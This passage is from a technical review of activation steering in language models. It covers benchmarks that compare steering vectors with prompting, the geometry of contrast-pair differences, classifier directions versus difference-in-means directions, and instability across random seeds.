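### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) made that comparison on a large scale. One of them, Christopher Manning, also co-created GloVe, one of the sets of word vectors that Rogers and colleagues tested. *AxBench* steered two instruction-following models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and the larger Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each, which gave four steering tasks with 500 concepts each.

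Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to break a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model then writes a short description of what seems to activate each feature. For each concept, the researchers generated 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without.

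To test a method, they gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions per concept and let it write up to 128 tokens (words or word fragments) in response to each. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions, and scored the method on the other half. A language model acting as judge gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for each of three qualities: how well it included the concept (c), how well it related to the instruction (i), and how fluent it was (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

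3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which counts as 0 if any of the three is 0. A response with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5. A fluent and relevant response that leaves out the concept gets 0, and so does one that talks about the concept and ignores the instruction. An ordinary average would give both of them 1.33. The harmonic mean therefore removes the credit for a common kind of striking steering example, in which the model can talk about nothing else.

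For the prompting baseline, Wu and colleagues had a language model write an instruction to include the concept, then put it before the ordinary instruction. They also included three forms of fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights or adds small trained components.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Average of all four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.894 |
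| Fine-tuning: LoReFT | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning: all weights | 0.714 | not run | 0.676 |
| Fine-tuning: LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.165 |
| Same, feature chosen with labelled data | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.157 |
| Method of Zou and colleagues | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
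| First principal component | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.026 |

(Fine-tuning of all weights covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.)

Prompting beat every steering method on all four tasks. The closest was ReFT-r1, a new method by Wu and colleagues that trains the vector directly to make the desired responses more likely. The difference in means, which Panickssery and colleagues had used, scored about a quarter as much as prompting. The gap was wider in the larger model. Averaged over two layers in each model, prompting scored 0.71 in the smaller model and 1.07 in the larger one, while the difference in means scored 0.24 in both.

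The second half of AxBench tested whether the same methods could detect a concept in a text. The difference in means did best, with an average score of 0.942, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier that only counts words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914. This comparison resembles Linzen's baselines much more than the prompting comparison does. At least on these machine-written texts, counting words could match most of the apparent skill at reading concepts from activations.

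### Objections and newer methods

AxBench's training data may have put the difference in means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote the examples without it, in response to different instructions. As with the smile vector, the difference in means therefore includes differences between the two models' writing as well as the concept. Panickssery and colleagues had designed their contrast pairs to prevent this kind of contamination. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues also paired examples at random for their version of Zou and colleagues' method.

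However, better-matched data do not seem to close the gap. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered three models toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, using data in which the same questions appear with instructions for and against each trait. They compared methods at the steering strength where the steered text was as coherent as the prompted text. Steering with the difference in means scored 29, 30 and 35 for the three models, and prompting scored 92, 96 and 72.

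Other objections concern the concepts in AxBench. Ziwen Xu and colleagues, in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), point out that features from sparse autoencoders are often very fine-grained, and that AxBench samples its instructions instead of designing them to test a particular concept. Few people would want to steer a model toward most of these features. Wu and colleagues themselves noted that the concept descriptions tend to be about individual words and miss more abstract ideas, and that this partly explains the poor results for sparse autoencoders.

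Two replies addressed that last point. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov selected features by their effect on the model's output, and nearly tripled the sparse autoencoder scores on the larger model. In *Steering LLMs?* (2026), Jørgensen and Hansen gave the features new, simpler labels, using the tags that people attach to their questions on Stack Exchange forums. Steering with these features scored close to LoRA. They acknowledge that it still scored below prompting, which also improved with the new labels, although their subtitle says that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. They add that prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train these models to follow prompts.

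New steering methods have done better. Heyman and Vandeputte collected the AxBench scores of several of them at layer 20 and added their own:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Difference in means, one layer | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| RePS vector, one layer | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Vector trained to imitate prompting, one layer | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Vectors trained to imitate prompting, all layers | 0.783 | 1.053 |
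| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Heyman and Vandeputte's best method, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |

Prompting no longer beats all steering, but it still beats every method in the comparison that adds one vector at one layer. The third and fourth rows show how much the score depends on how researchers find the vector. In the larger model, a trained vector at a single layer scored almost three times as high as the difference in means, although the steering step was still plain addition.

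The methods that beat prompting on both models also make use of it. HyperSteer is a network that takes a written steering instruction as input and predicts how to change the activations. Heyman and Vandeputte recorded how a steering prompt changed the model's activations, then trained their method to make the same changes without the prompt. They found that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some positions in the text and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength at every position. Their best method therefore replaces the fixed strength α with one that it computes from the activations at each position. It beats prompting only slightly on the larger model, and on the smaller one it beats prompting but gives noticeably less relevant answers.

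Adding steering to a prompt can also help. On a test of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time with prompting alone and 93.1% of the time with prompting plus a single-layer steering method, with almost no loss of coherence.

### How far the parallel goes

In both fields, a systematic comparison with a simple alternative came after a striking demonstration, three years later for analogies and a little under two for steering. Researchers used analogies as evidence about how word vectors represent meaning, so the 24% accuracy that comes from just returning the nearest neighbour of b doesn't count towards that evidence. Steering, by contrast, is a tool, and a steering vector that performs worse than a prompt may still do what its makers said it does. AxBench is evidence against steering as a practical way to control a model, but much weaker evidence about whether honesty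 or corrigibility is a direction. It also leaves out some of the reasons for wanting an alternative to prompts, such as resistance to users who try to override them.

The founding papers on steering did include some comparisons with prompting. Li and colleagues compared Inference-Time Intervention with few-shot prompting, in which the model first reads some worked examples, and Panickssery and colleagues compared their vectors with system prompts. But the field lacked a common test with many concepts and all the main methods.

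The case for a forgotten lesson is therefore weaker here than it first appears. Someone who remembered Linzen's paper would have asked how well the model scores without the vector, as most steering researchers did. They could not have learned to try a prompt from the critiques of word analogies, because word vectors do not follow instructions. The general advice to try the simplest alternative first would have been enough, but it is so familiar in machine learning that nobody needed the word-vector literature to know it.

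## When individual differences do not point the same way

Averaging many differences into one direction makes sense only if the differences are nearly parallel. A corrigibility vector, for example, requires the step from an incorrigible answer to a corrigible one to be roughly the same for every question. By 2020, word-vector researchers could directly measure how parallel such differences were. Steering researchers measured this in 2025 and found that it predicted fairly well which behaviours would be hard to steer.

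### How agreement sets the length of the mean

Take n contrast pairs and scale the difference within each pair to length 1, which gives u₁ to uₙ. Let c be the average cosine between two of these differences, and let m be their mean. The squared length of m is the average of all n² products uᵢ · uⱼ. In n of those products a vector meets itself, which gives 1, and the rest average c, so

|m|² = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

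With many pairs, the 1/n terms nearly vanish, and the mean m has length about √c. This length is also the average cosine between the individual differences and the mean direction, because the average of uᵢ · m / |m| is m · m / |m| = |m|.

When c falls from 0.64 to 0.04, the angle between a typical difference and the mean grows from about 37 degrees to about 78. The mean's length falls from 0.8 to 0.2, so 80% of the length has cancelled out. Small samples make agreement look better than it is. With only one pair, the mean is that pair's difference, so the alignment is perfect. Fournier and colleagues point out that even 50 differences with nothing in common (c = 0) have an alignment of 0.14 with their mean.

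The mean can be precise even when the pairs agree little. With c = 0.04 and 500 pairs, it is about 12 degrees from the direction it would reach with unlimited data. The mean's usefulness depends on why the pairs disagree. If the cause is noise, such as accidents of wording, averaging removes it, as it did for faces. If the model represents the behaviour differently from question to question, averaging gives a precise estimate of a direction that fits few of the questions. The value of c can be the same in both cases.

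Alignment also does not measure the size of a steering effect, so an alignment of 0.2 does not mean steering works a fifth as well as it could. Raising α can lengthen a short vector, and a small change in one direction may strongly affect the model's later layers while a large change in another has no effect.

### Parallel offsets between words

Fournier and colleagues separated the similarity of the offsets from the similarity of the words, which let them work out how parallel the offsets would need to be. For word vectors of length 1, the correct answer b* ranks above the starting word b only if the dot product of the two offsets is larger than 1 minus the cosine between b and b*. If the offsets are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5.

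They measured the actual cosines in a standard set of word vectors, using 40 relations with about 50 word pairs each. The table gives averages for four broad types of relation. The alignment column is calculated from the cosines with the formula above.

| Type of relation | Average cosine between offsets | Alignment with the mean | Average cosine after shuffling | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
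| Inflection (such as plurals) | 0.295 | 0.56 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation (such as adding "re-") | 0.156 | 0.42 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge (such as capitals) | 0.198 | 0.46 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Word meaning (such as synonyms) | 0.031 | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

All four averages are well below 0.5. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the offsets were not similar enough for the arithmetic.

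The last two columns show why true pairs need to be compared with shuffled ones. The names of countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so any step from a country to a capital goes in roughly the same direction, even from France to Beijing. Shuffling the pairs in this way lowered the average cosine for world knowledge only from 0.198 to 0.170, so most of the apparent regularity came from the two groups being in different places. Pairing consistency corrects for this by measuring the probability that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, with 0.5 being chance. By this measure, plurals and other inflections have a real common direction, but the evidence for capitals is much weaker.

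The choice of measure also changed which word vectors looked best. On inflections, Numberbatch, which also draws on a database of general knowledge, got 36% of the usual analogy questions right, against 69% for the standard set. But its pairing consistency was higher than the standard set's, at 0.924.

### Agreement and reversals in Llama 2

Tan and colleagues found that steering often backfires on individual questions, but left much of the variation unexplained. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues looked for the cause in the examples used to compute the vector. They steered the smaller of the two Llama 2 chat models that Panickssery and colleagues had used, with 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind.

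Braun and colleagues first checked whether better prompts would help. The usual method appends the answer to the question and records the activations there. They also tried putting an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before the question, and adding five worked examples. Using one or more of these three elements gives seven prompt types. For each type and dataset, they made a vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 questions.

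Averaged over the datasets, all seven prompt types moved the model toward the target answer, and none was clearly best. But they also moved it the wrong way on 29% to 43% of the questions, depending on the type. This share varied much more between datasets, from 3% to 50%. On the six least steerable datasets, the model moved the wrong way on about half of the questions, and some prompt types had a negative average effect.

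Behaviours that were hard to steer with one prompt type were mostly hard to steer with the others, even though the vectors were often quite different. Pairs of vectors made from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so some were almost at right angles and still worked about equally well. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each behaviour has one true direction that every method of making vectors approximates.

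Datasets with higher alignment between the individual differences and their mean had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that in the most steerable datasets, a single difference was typically about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable ones, it was more than four times as long, because the differences cancelled out more in the average. If the differences within a dataset are about equally long, as Braun found, the alignment is about 0.5 (c of about 0.25) in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 (c of less than 0.06) in the least steerable.

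Even the best of these behaviours had differences about 60 degrees away from the steering vector. The range is also close to the one for word offsets, where inflections had a c of 0.295 and word meanings 0.031. The comparison is loose because the two spaces have different numbers of dimensions, but the differences behind steering vectors do not seem to have been better aligned than the offsets behind word analogies.

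The link between alignment and effect size may come partly from the method. Braun added each vector at its natural length, with the strength set to 1. When the individual differences disagree, the vector is shorter and so has less effect. The link between alignment and reversals is better evidence that alignment itself matters, since shortening a vector does not reverse its direction.

### Separation between positive and negative examples

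Braun and colleagues found that a second predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the line through their means. They measured this with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the means divided by the typical spread within each group. For bell-shaped groups with equal spread, the distributions overlap by about 62% at a d′ of 1 and about 5% at a d′ of 4. The groups were fully apart in the most steerable datasets and overlapped in the least steerable ones.

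Alignment can be perfect even when separation is poor. Suppose three questions have negative and positive examples at 1 and 2, 5 and 6, and 9 and 10 along the line. The differences are identical, but the groups overlap heavily. Adding 1 moves each negative example exactly onto its positive partner. If later layers respond to the change, steering should work. If they respond to the position on the line, for instance by treating anything above 7 as corrigible, steering will change nothing for these questions. Separation and alignment rose and fell together in Braun's data, so the experiment does not show which of them matters.

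Braun also tried directions from trained linear classifiers, and these separated the groups completely even in a dataset that was hard to steer. That separation is unsurprising, because a flat boundary can almost always split 1,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions correctly, whatever their labels.

### When higher agreement did not help

The prompt types offer a natural test of whether higher agreement improves steering. When the prompt had an instruction before the question and no answer appended, ten pairs gave a vector whose cosine with the full-data vector was above 0.95 on most datasets. This requires the agreement c to be about 0.5, roughly twice the value for the best datasets under the usual recipe, but these vectors did not steer better.

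A likely reason is that all the positive prompts for a behaviour begin with one instruction, and all the negative prompts begin with the opposite instruction. Every difference therefore includes the difference between the two instructions, and this shared part makes the differences more parallel whether or not it helps with steering. The offsets between countries and capitals had a similar problem, since two groups in different places produce parallel offsets even without a consistent relation between the pairs. Alignment can therefore help compare behaviours under one recipe, but choosing the recipe with the highest alignment may not improve steering.

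Braun concluded instead that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better training data probably cannot fix it. The similar results for all seven prompt types support this to some extent. However, all the test questions used the format of the usual recipe, which, as Braun acknowledges, could have favoured vectors made the same way. The seven prompt types also used the same questions, so they are weak evidence about what better questions would do. Braun also notes that the evidence is correlational, and that a coherent representation of the behaviour could be causing both the high alignment and the good steering.

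### Newer models and free text

The correlation also appears in models other than Llama 2. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 38 multiple-choice datasets. The correlation between alignment and steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across models, and it held when they controlled for the layer or the dataset.

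They considered the best predictor to be a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance of the two groups. It had a higher ordinary correlation than alignment in five of the six models. Alignment had the higher rank correlation in all six, but by small margins, so their results do not clearly show which is better. The ratio does not depend on how positive and negative examples are paired, yet it predicts about as well as alignment. This suggests that steering may depend less on consistent pairs than on a clear gap between the groups.

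To find out why such measures work, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations from one known direction plus random amounts of others. Alignment had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the difference in means matched the known direction. This supports using alignment to check whether the difference in means has found the right direction. However, they built that direction into the data, and it is uncertain whether a behaviour like corrigibility has one.

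In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered a Llama 3.1 model toward 50 behaviours, personalities and famous people, and had GPT-4.1 score the free-text answers. The size of the gap between positive and negative examples had essentially no correlation with the scores (−0.045). This gap doesn't measure alignment, or how closely the individual differences point the same way, because a few long differences in conflicting directions can leave a larger gap than many short, parallel ones. Bas and Novak also describe their measure inconsistently, first as a difference in activations and elsewhere as a difference in how strongly the examples express the trait. Their result is a reason not to rely on the size of the gap, but it doesn't settle whether alignment predicts anything in free text.

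They also noticed that the gap shrank as they added examples, even though steering improved. If they were measuring activations, the formula for |m|² predicts this, because its 1/n term inflates the length when there are few examples.

### What the older test could have offered in 2023

Researchers were already looking at offsets directly nearly a decade before steering took off. As Fournier and colleagues recount, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that choosing the word with the most parallel offset failed on questions that the usual rule got right.

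Steering researchers could have used the same measurement to test a direction before applying it. Panickssery and colleagues already had hundreds of pairs of activations for each behaviour. Computing the cosines between the differences takes seconds and requires no text generation. The results would have shown that the differences agreed much less for some behaviours than for others, and so where to look for reversals despite a good average. Turner and colleagues would have needed more pairs first, because a single pair gives only one difference.

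Shuffling the pairs, so that the positive example for one question is matched with the negative example for another, would have been just as easy. This leaves the steering vector unchanged, because the difference in means does not depend on the pairing, but, as Braun notes, it can change how closely the individual differences agree. Comparing true and shuffled pairs would have helped to show whether the agreement came from the individual pairs or only from a general gap between the positive and negative examples.

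The older work could not have shown how much agreement steering needs. In the analogy test, the answer is the nearest word, so geometry determines the outcome and a threshold of about 0.5 follows from the rule. Braun added vectors at layer 13 of a 32-layer model, and the remaining layers transform the activations before the model produces an answer. No known formula predicts the change in the answer from the alignment at layer 13. Someone who measured c = 0.06 for a behaviour in 2023 would have had good reason to be suspicious, but would still have had to steer many behaviours, as Braun later did, to learn what that value implied for steering. The measure also gives only one figure per dataset, so it does not identify the questions on which steering will backfire.

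The paper by Braun and colleagues cites no studies of word vectors. Anna Rogers, who co-wrote the 2017 critique of analogies, appears in its references only as an editor of the proceedings that contain the datasets. A background chapter in Braun's thesis covers word vectors, citing Mikolov and colleagues for the king and queen example and Bolukbasi and colleagues for gender bias. The thesis does not cite Levy and Goldberg, Linzen, the 2017 paper by Rogers and colleagues, or Fournier and colleagues.

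## Concept vectors that classify well but are unstable or steer poorly

Kim and colleagues found directions by training a classifier rather than by averaging, and so did some steering researchers. A classifier can tell examples of a concept from other examples almost perfectly and still give a direction that changes on retraining, or that has little effect when added to the activations. Image researchers documented both problems. In language models, one of the founding steering papers reported the weak effect in 2023, while evidence of the instability came mostly from 2025 on.

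### Testing with concept activation vectors

The method that Kim and colleagues used to measure how much stripes matter for the "zebra" score has five steps:

1. Collect pictures of the concept and a batch of random pictures, and record the network's activations on both at one layer. In some cases 30 pictures of the concept were enough.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary.
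3. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the score for "zebra" rises as the activations move along v. This is S = g · v, where g is the gradient, the list of rates at which the score rises with each activation.
4. Take the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. This share is the concept's score.
5. Repeat everything with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5.

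The last step matters because only the sign of S counts, and a small change in v can flip it. Suppose g is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. If using another batch of random pictures turns v by 13 degrees, to (0.4, 0.92), S becomes −0.12. If a concept's direction varies this much between batches, the concept will score high in some runs and low in others, and a t-test will reject it. In one layer of a well-known image classifier, the "dotted" concept at first scored high for zebras. The test removed it, and "striped" was the most important concept with every vector that passed.

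Kim and colleagues also tested the method on a case where they roughly knew the right answer. They wrote captions such as "cab" into pictures and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on pictures without them, so they could tell what each network was using from how it did on those pictures. The concept scores closely matched these results.

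The method included a check against chance, which most steering papers in 2023 lacked. But only the random pictures change from run to run, so the check can't detect a bias in the concept pictures. If most of the striped pictures also show grass, all 500 vectors will partly represent grass, and the scores will be consistent but misleading.

### Scores that depend on the layer and the examples

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, looked for errors that remain after the significance test. They built Elements, a set of artificial pictures of simple shapes with chosen colours and textures, so that they knew which concepts defined each class.

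For the class "solid red squares", the score for the concept "cross" implied at one layer that a cross makes the class more likely, and at the next layer that it makes the class less likely. Yet classifiers recognised the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In a network trained on ordinary photographs, stripes seemed to matter for tigers and leopards only near the end of the network, although classifiers recognised stripes with over 96% accuracy throughout.

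To find out how common this was, they calculated

|2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers at which the concept scores higher than random vectors do. The result is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for the photographs, so most layers usually agreed. But it was 0.5 or lower, which means a split of three to one or worse, for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% in the photographs.

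Some disagreement between concept vectors at different layers is unavoidable. Nicolson and colleagues proved that adding a vector at one layer can have exactly the same effect on every input as adding a vector at a later layer only if the network between the two layers is linear apart from a repeating component. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. This matters less for steering a network than for explaining it, because someone who wants to steer can try every layer and keep the best, as Tan and colleagues did.

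Correlated labels were again a problem. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only red shapes. The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles, but "red" also scored high for it. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. More likely, the vector for "red" also partly represented "triangle". Vectors could also depend on location. A vector trained on pictures with stripes on the left represented stripes on the left specifically, and gave different scores from one trained on stripes on the right.

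The choice of negative examples also mattered. Classifiers for medical concepts in pictures of skin lesions reached only 50–65% accuracy when the negative examples were random pictures, but 60–75% when they were pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the concept. Nicolson and colleagues recommended testing several layers, checking how similar the vectors for related concepts are, and mapping which parts of the picture a vector depends on. They did not conclude that people should give up concept activation vectors.

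### Why a good classifier can point the wrong way

Even with plenty of well-chosen examples, a classifier's direction can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Write the difference in means as μ⁺ − μ⁻. If both groups are bell-shaped and spread out in the same way, the best linear classifier uses a different direction:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies within a group and how strongly the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which the examples vary a lot.

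Suppose a model has two numbers per sentence. The first rises with politeness and with length, and the second rises with length only. Polite and rude sentences are equally long on average, so the difference in means is (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so the rows of Σ are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). The formula then gives, apart from a scale factor,

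w = (1, −0.8)

The second number contains no information about politeness on its own, but it indicates how much of the first number is due to length. Subtracting 0.8 times the second number from the first removes most of the effect of length and raises accuracy from 69% to 80%, so w is better for telling polite sentences from rude ones.

This direction is probably worse for steering. It points 39 degrees away from the difference in means, and adding it lowers the second number by 0.8 while raising the first by 1. If later layers use the second number to set length, the text will get shorter as well as more polite.

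Researchers who study brain recordings knew this well. In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues showed how to turn a classifier's weights back into the pattern that the signal produces, by multiplying them by the covariance. In the example, Σw is (0.36, 0), which has the same direction as the difference in means. The correction later became a function in a software package for analysing brain recordings, so researchers can apply it without having read the original argument. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* used it to recover the signal's pattern from classifier weights.

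Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, applied the argument to concept activation vectors. They called the classifier's direction a filter and the corrected one a pattern, and proved that for a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the difference in means. They also noted that a classifier's direction depends on the units of the activations. If one activation becomes 1,000 times larger, the difference in means grows 1,000-fold in that dimension, while the weight in an ordinary logistic classifier shrinks 1,000-fold.

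To compare the classifier's direction with the difference in means, they took pictures with and without an added concept, such as a timestamp on a photograph of a skin lesion, and treated the change in activations as the true direction. At all 13 layers they tested in one network, and on all three of their datasets, the classifier separated the pictures better, but the difference in means was closer to the true direction. This test favours the difference in means almost by design, because the "true direction" is itself a difference in activations between pictures with and without the concept.

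Their experiments on correcting networks are better evidence. A network trained on the skin photographs had learned to use the timestamps as a shortcut, so they retrained it with a penalty for relying on the timestamp direction. Before the correction, the timestamp accounted for 62% of what the network based its decisions on, by a standard measure of relevance. Retraining reduced this to 55% when the direction came from the most common type of classifier, and to 26% when it was the difference in means. In two other networks, though, neither direction made much difference. Pahde and colleagues noted that a classifier may still be better for detecting a concept.

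### Comparing directions for truthfulness

*Inference-Time Intervention* includes a similar comparison for a language model. Li and colleagues tested their probes' directions, the difference in means, random directions, and directions from Contrast-Consistent Search, which uses pairs of answers without labels for which answer is true. They tuned the steering strength separately for each direction. The table gives their results for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA.

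| Direction | Best strength | Truthful and informative | Change in other predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 5 | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference in means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by answering "I have no comment" to everything. The last column shows how much steering changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text.

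Steering along the probe's direction raised the score by 4.3 points, and steering along the difference in means raised it by 11.8. Random directions did almost nothing, so a strong push alone does not explain the gains. In an appendix, Li and colleagues gave the same explanation as Pahde and colleagues: when activations vary more in some directions than in others, the best boundary may not be perpendicular to the difference in means, and the direction most correlated with truth may not be the one that causes truthful answers.

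The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the gap of 7.5 points between the difference in means and the probe is only 1.5 times the larger of their standard deviations, which were about 5 points and 1 point respectively over five runs (reading the published figures as fractions). Five runs is also far fewer than the 500 typical in the 2017 paper, although Wattenberg and Viégas co-wrote both. Second, the difference in means disturbed the model's other predictions more than four times as much as the probe did. This may be partly because steering strength was measured in standard deviations of the activations along each direction. Activations tend to vary less along a classifier's direction, so a standard deviation is a shorter step there. In the politeness example, it is 0.47 along the classifier's direction and 1 along the difference in means.

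Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, removed the second weakness by comparing directions at the same side effect, which they measured as the change in predictions on neutral sentences. They also tested a whole range of directions, given by

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, w is close to the classifier's direction. When λ is very large, the covariance hardly matters and w has the direction of the difference in means.

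Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three recent models. At their main layer, the direction that best detected a concept was never the one that steered best. The best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detecting direction was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. But the difference in means was not always the best choice. For sentiment, a direction partway along the range they tested steered 27% to 56% more strongly, although this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used matched texts for detecting and steering. They acknowledge that two directions that disturb neutral sentences equally may still disturb the task by different amounts.

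The difference in means and a probe's direction are sometimes close. *AxBench* found that the difference in means steered better, but *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports cosines of 0.98 and 0.99 between the two directions for compassion in two models. For honesty, the cosine was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 in the other, where honest and dishonest examples overlapped more. The range that Sadeghi and Becker tested suggests a possible reason for the high values. Most people who train classifiers penalize large weights, and a strong penalty has a similar effect to a large λ.

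Language-model researchers could learn this lesson from their own experiments. Li and colleagues did so only about a year after Pahde and colleagues first described it for image classifiers, and then used the difference in means for nearly all their other results. Zou and colleagues gave a similar warning. Anyone who has both a probe and a difference in means can try both and see which works. It is harder to notice by accident that another run would have produced a different direction.

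### Different random seeds, different directions

Many training methods start from random numbers determined by a value called a seed, so the directions they find can change with the seed even if the data stay the same. The difference in means has no seed, so the same examples always give the same vector.

People who worked with word vectors had known about this kind of instability for years. *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (Leszczynski, May and colleagues, 2020) cites six studies from 2016 to 2019 in which a word's nearest neighbours varied a lot between training runs with different settings. It also reports that training word vectors on 1% more text could change 15% of the predictions of a sentiment classifier that used them. Larger vectors reduced this instability, up to a point.

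Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found large differences between steering vectors trained for the same purpose. They gave a model facts about things with code names, such as the distances from "City 12345" to other cities, or the outputs of an unnamed mathematical function. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained only a vector, which they added wherever the code name appeared. With this vector, the model could often work out what the code name stood for.

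An obvious alternative is to subtract the average activations for the code name from those for the real name, such as "London". This also worked well in early layers. But for the functions compared, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with these differences, and vectors trained with different seeds had low cosine similarity with each other.

Vectors from different training runs can have low cosines with each other and still work in the same way. Suppose each vector is s + e, where s is the same in every run and e is a random part that has no effect on the model. If e is at right angles to s and twice as long, and the random parts of different runs are unrelated, the cosine between the vectors from two runs is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

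Models seem to ignore much of what people add to their activations. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, random directions had almost no effect, even at a strength of 20 standard deviations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more direct test on vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment in two models. Adding a random direction at right angles to the steering vector changed the results by 0.06 to 0.16 standard deviations on average, and statisticians usually regard anything below 0.2 as negligible. This insensitivity would help explain why Braun and colleagues got similar steering from vectors that were almost at right angles to each other.

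So training with different seeds can produce different steering vectors that have similar effects. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour. It matters more for claims that a particular vector is the model's representation of London or honesty, since another seed would have produced a different vector that fits the claim equally well.

Features learned by sparse autoencoders have the same problem. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations. Each had 16,384 features, and the autoencoders differed only in their starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.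 Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

The unstable features were mostly minor. They were active less than half as often as the stable features, and their descriptions more often concerned word fragments or punctuation. Deleting unstable features did less damage to the model's predictions than deleting a quarter as many stable ones.

Many of the unstable features also seem to be different descriptions of the same subspace, the part of the space that a set of directions spans. Two autoencoders can choose different features within it, just as a point on a map can be located by its distance north and east or by its distance northeast and northwest. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run approximated the unstable features of the other runs well, even though few individual features matched.

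They reproduced this in artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Different runs found the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work but, as they say, doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. The subspaces in GPT-2 were also much less compact than a plane, with an effective size of 59% to 65% of the available dimensions, so two of them would overlap a good deal by chance.

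Gerasimov and colleagues then repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written descriptions of its features could still score well, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real. But very few of these features reappeared in other runs. Retraining exposed directions that came from chance, as it did in the method of Kim and colleagues. Gerasimov and colleagues do not cite that earlier check.

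## Concept removal, where the lesson was carried over

Researchers also use latent directions to delete concepts, by subtracting the part of a vector that lies along a direction instead of adding the direction to it. In 2019, two critics showed that a concept deleted this way could still be recovered from the rest of the vector. Researchers working on concept removal kept testing for this weakness, first in word vectors and then in much larger language models.

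### Removing gender by projection

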